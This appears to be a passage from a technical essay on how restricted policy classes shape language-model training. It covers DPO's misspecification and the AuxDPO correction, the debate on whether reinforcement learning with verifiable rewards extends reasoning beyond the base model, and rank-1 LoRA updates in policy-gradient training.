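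Developers often train language models on human preferences in two stages. They first fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of responses, then use reinforcement learning to maximise the reward r, with the usual penalty of weight β for divergence from a reference model π_ref. As in the constrained case, the best policy π* among all distributions has an explicit form, here proportional to π_ref·e^{r/β}, and so

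r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z,

where Z is the same for all responses to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this equation to skip the reward model. A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels, and ordinary supervised training can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

The equation holds only if the class contains π*. Every policy in the class corresponds to an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if no implicit reward matches the true one, the policy DPO picks depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the comparison data.

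Their example has one prompt and three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^{−θ} and 1. The reference policy is uniform, at θ = 0. The class does not contain π*, but it does contain good policies, because the policy comes arbitrarily close to always giving the best response as θ falls. The table shows the results for β = 10.

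| Training method | θ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33.3% | 1.000 |
| Two stages, with an exact reward model | −0.053 | 35.1% | 1.018 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.043 | 34.8% | 1.014 |
| DPO, almost only the first response against the third | +0.100 | 30.1% | 0.968 |

In the last row, DPO fits the preference for the first response over the third by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of the best response. The resulting policy is worse than the initial one, even with unlimited error-free data and perfect optimisation. DPO starts to move θ in the wrong direction when the comparison between the first and third responses is about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. If the pairs came from the uniform reference policy, all three comparisons would be equally common and DPO would move θ in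 the right direction. But preference data often come from other models, and then the comparisons need not be equally common.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a free variable to the implicit reward of each response but allows only combinations that would leave the two-stage solution unchanged when β is large. In the example, the variables for the first two responses must be equal. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0), and only the first part affects the policy. AuxDPO therefore gives θ = −0.05 whatever the mix of comparisons.

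The tests of AuxDPO used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general preference data, the largest model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the benchmark, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO did best in most comparisons. The gains do not prove that a missing optimum caused DPO's shortfall, because AuxDPO's extra variables could also absorb errors in the preference labels.

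### Solutions that the base model already finds

Models that solve mathematics and coding problems often learn from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training produces new solutions or makes solutions the model could already produce more frequent. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

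The trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them as the number of attempts (k) grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' results. Among the hardest grade-school problems that one base model solved, Yue and colleagues found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25.

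Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because all problems share the same weights. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.0005. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 56%.

Limited representational capacity cannot explain these results. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. It solved more problems than its base model at every k, even though both have the same architecture. The policy class therefore contains better policies that reinforcement learning from that base model did not find.

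This may be because an answer affects a policy gradient step only if it is sampled. A softmax policy gives every possible answer a positive probability, so the policy class does not exclude any solution, but a correct answer may rarely be sampled. If its probability is 1 in 10,000 and training draws eight samples per problem, it appears about once in 1,250 visits to that problem. The distribution mismatch coefficient does not capture this problem because it measures poor coverage of states, not actions.

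A month later, Liu, Diao and colleagues took the opposite position in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left that possibility open. When they raised the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so their results do not establish a general limit for reinforcement learning.

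Later work supports part of each position. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved only after training. That comparison had the model always choose the most likely next token. With sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. The study also found that short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training modestly improved reasoning. The disagreement continues. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning constrains language models, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues that it can extend their abilities.

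### When a small class is enough

If training mainly makes existing solutions more likely, it may not need many ways to change the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only an added product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 1, two vectors determine the change to each matrix. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this leaves about 3 million to train, or 0.04%.

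Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared such updates with training all the weights. In policy gradient training on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 updates reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the runs. Results were similar for a second model trained on a larger, harder problem set, including on held-out competition problems. *Tina* likewise reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA was competitive with other models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base.

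Thinking Machines explain this by comparing how much information training provides with how much an update can store. In a policy gradient method, an episode with a right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit of information about the reward function. One run used 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update can store about 6 million bits, based on an estimate they cite that networks store two bits per parameter. Supervised training provides information with every token, and low-rank updates did fall behind there once the dataset was large enough.

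Updates restricted to the attention layers did worse than updates to the other main layers, even when both had about the same number of parameters, so performance depends on more than parameter count. A small policy class can therefore work well, provided it allows the right changes near the starting policy.

Rank-1 updates form a class that is far from universal over all policies, so these experiments show that useful training does not require universality. They do not show that this class contains an optimal policy, because full training may also have stopped well short of the optimum.
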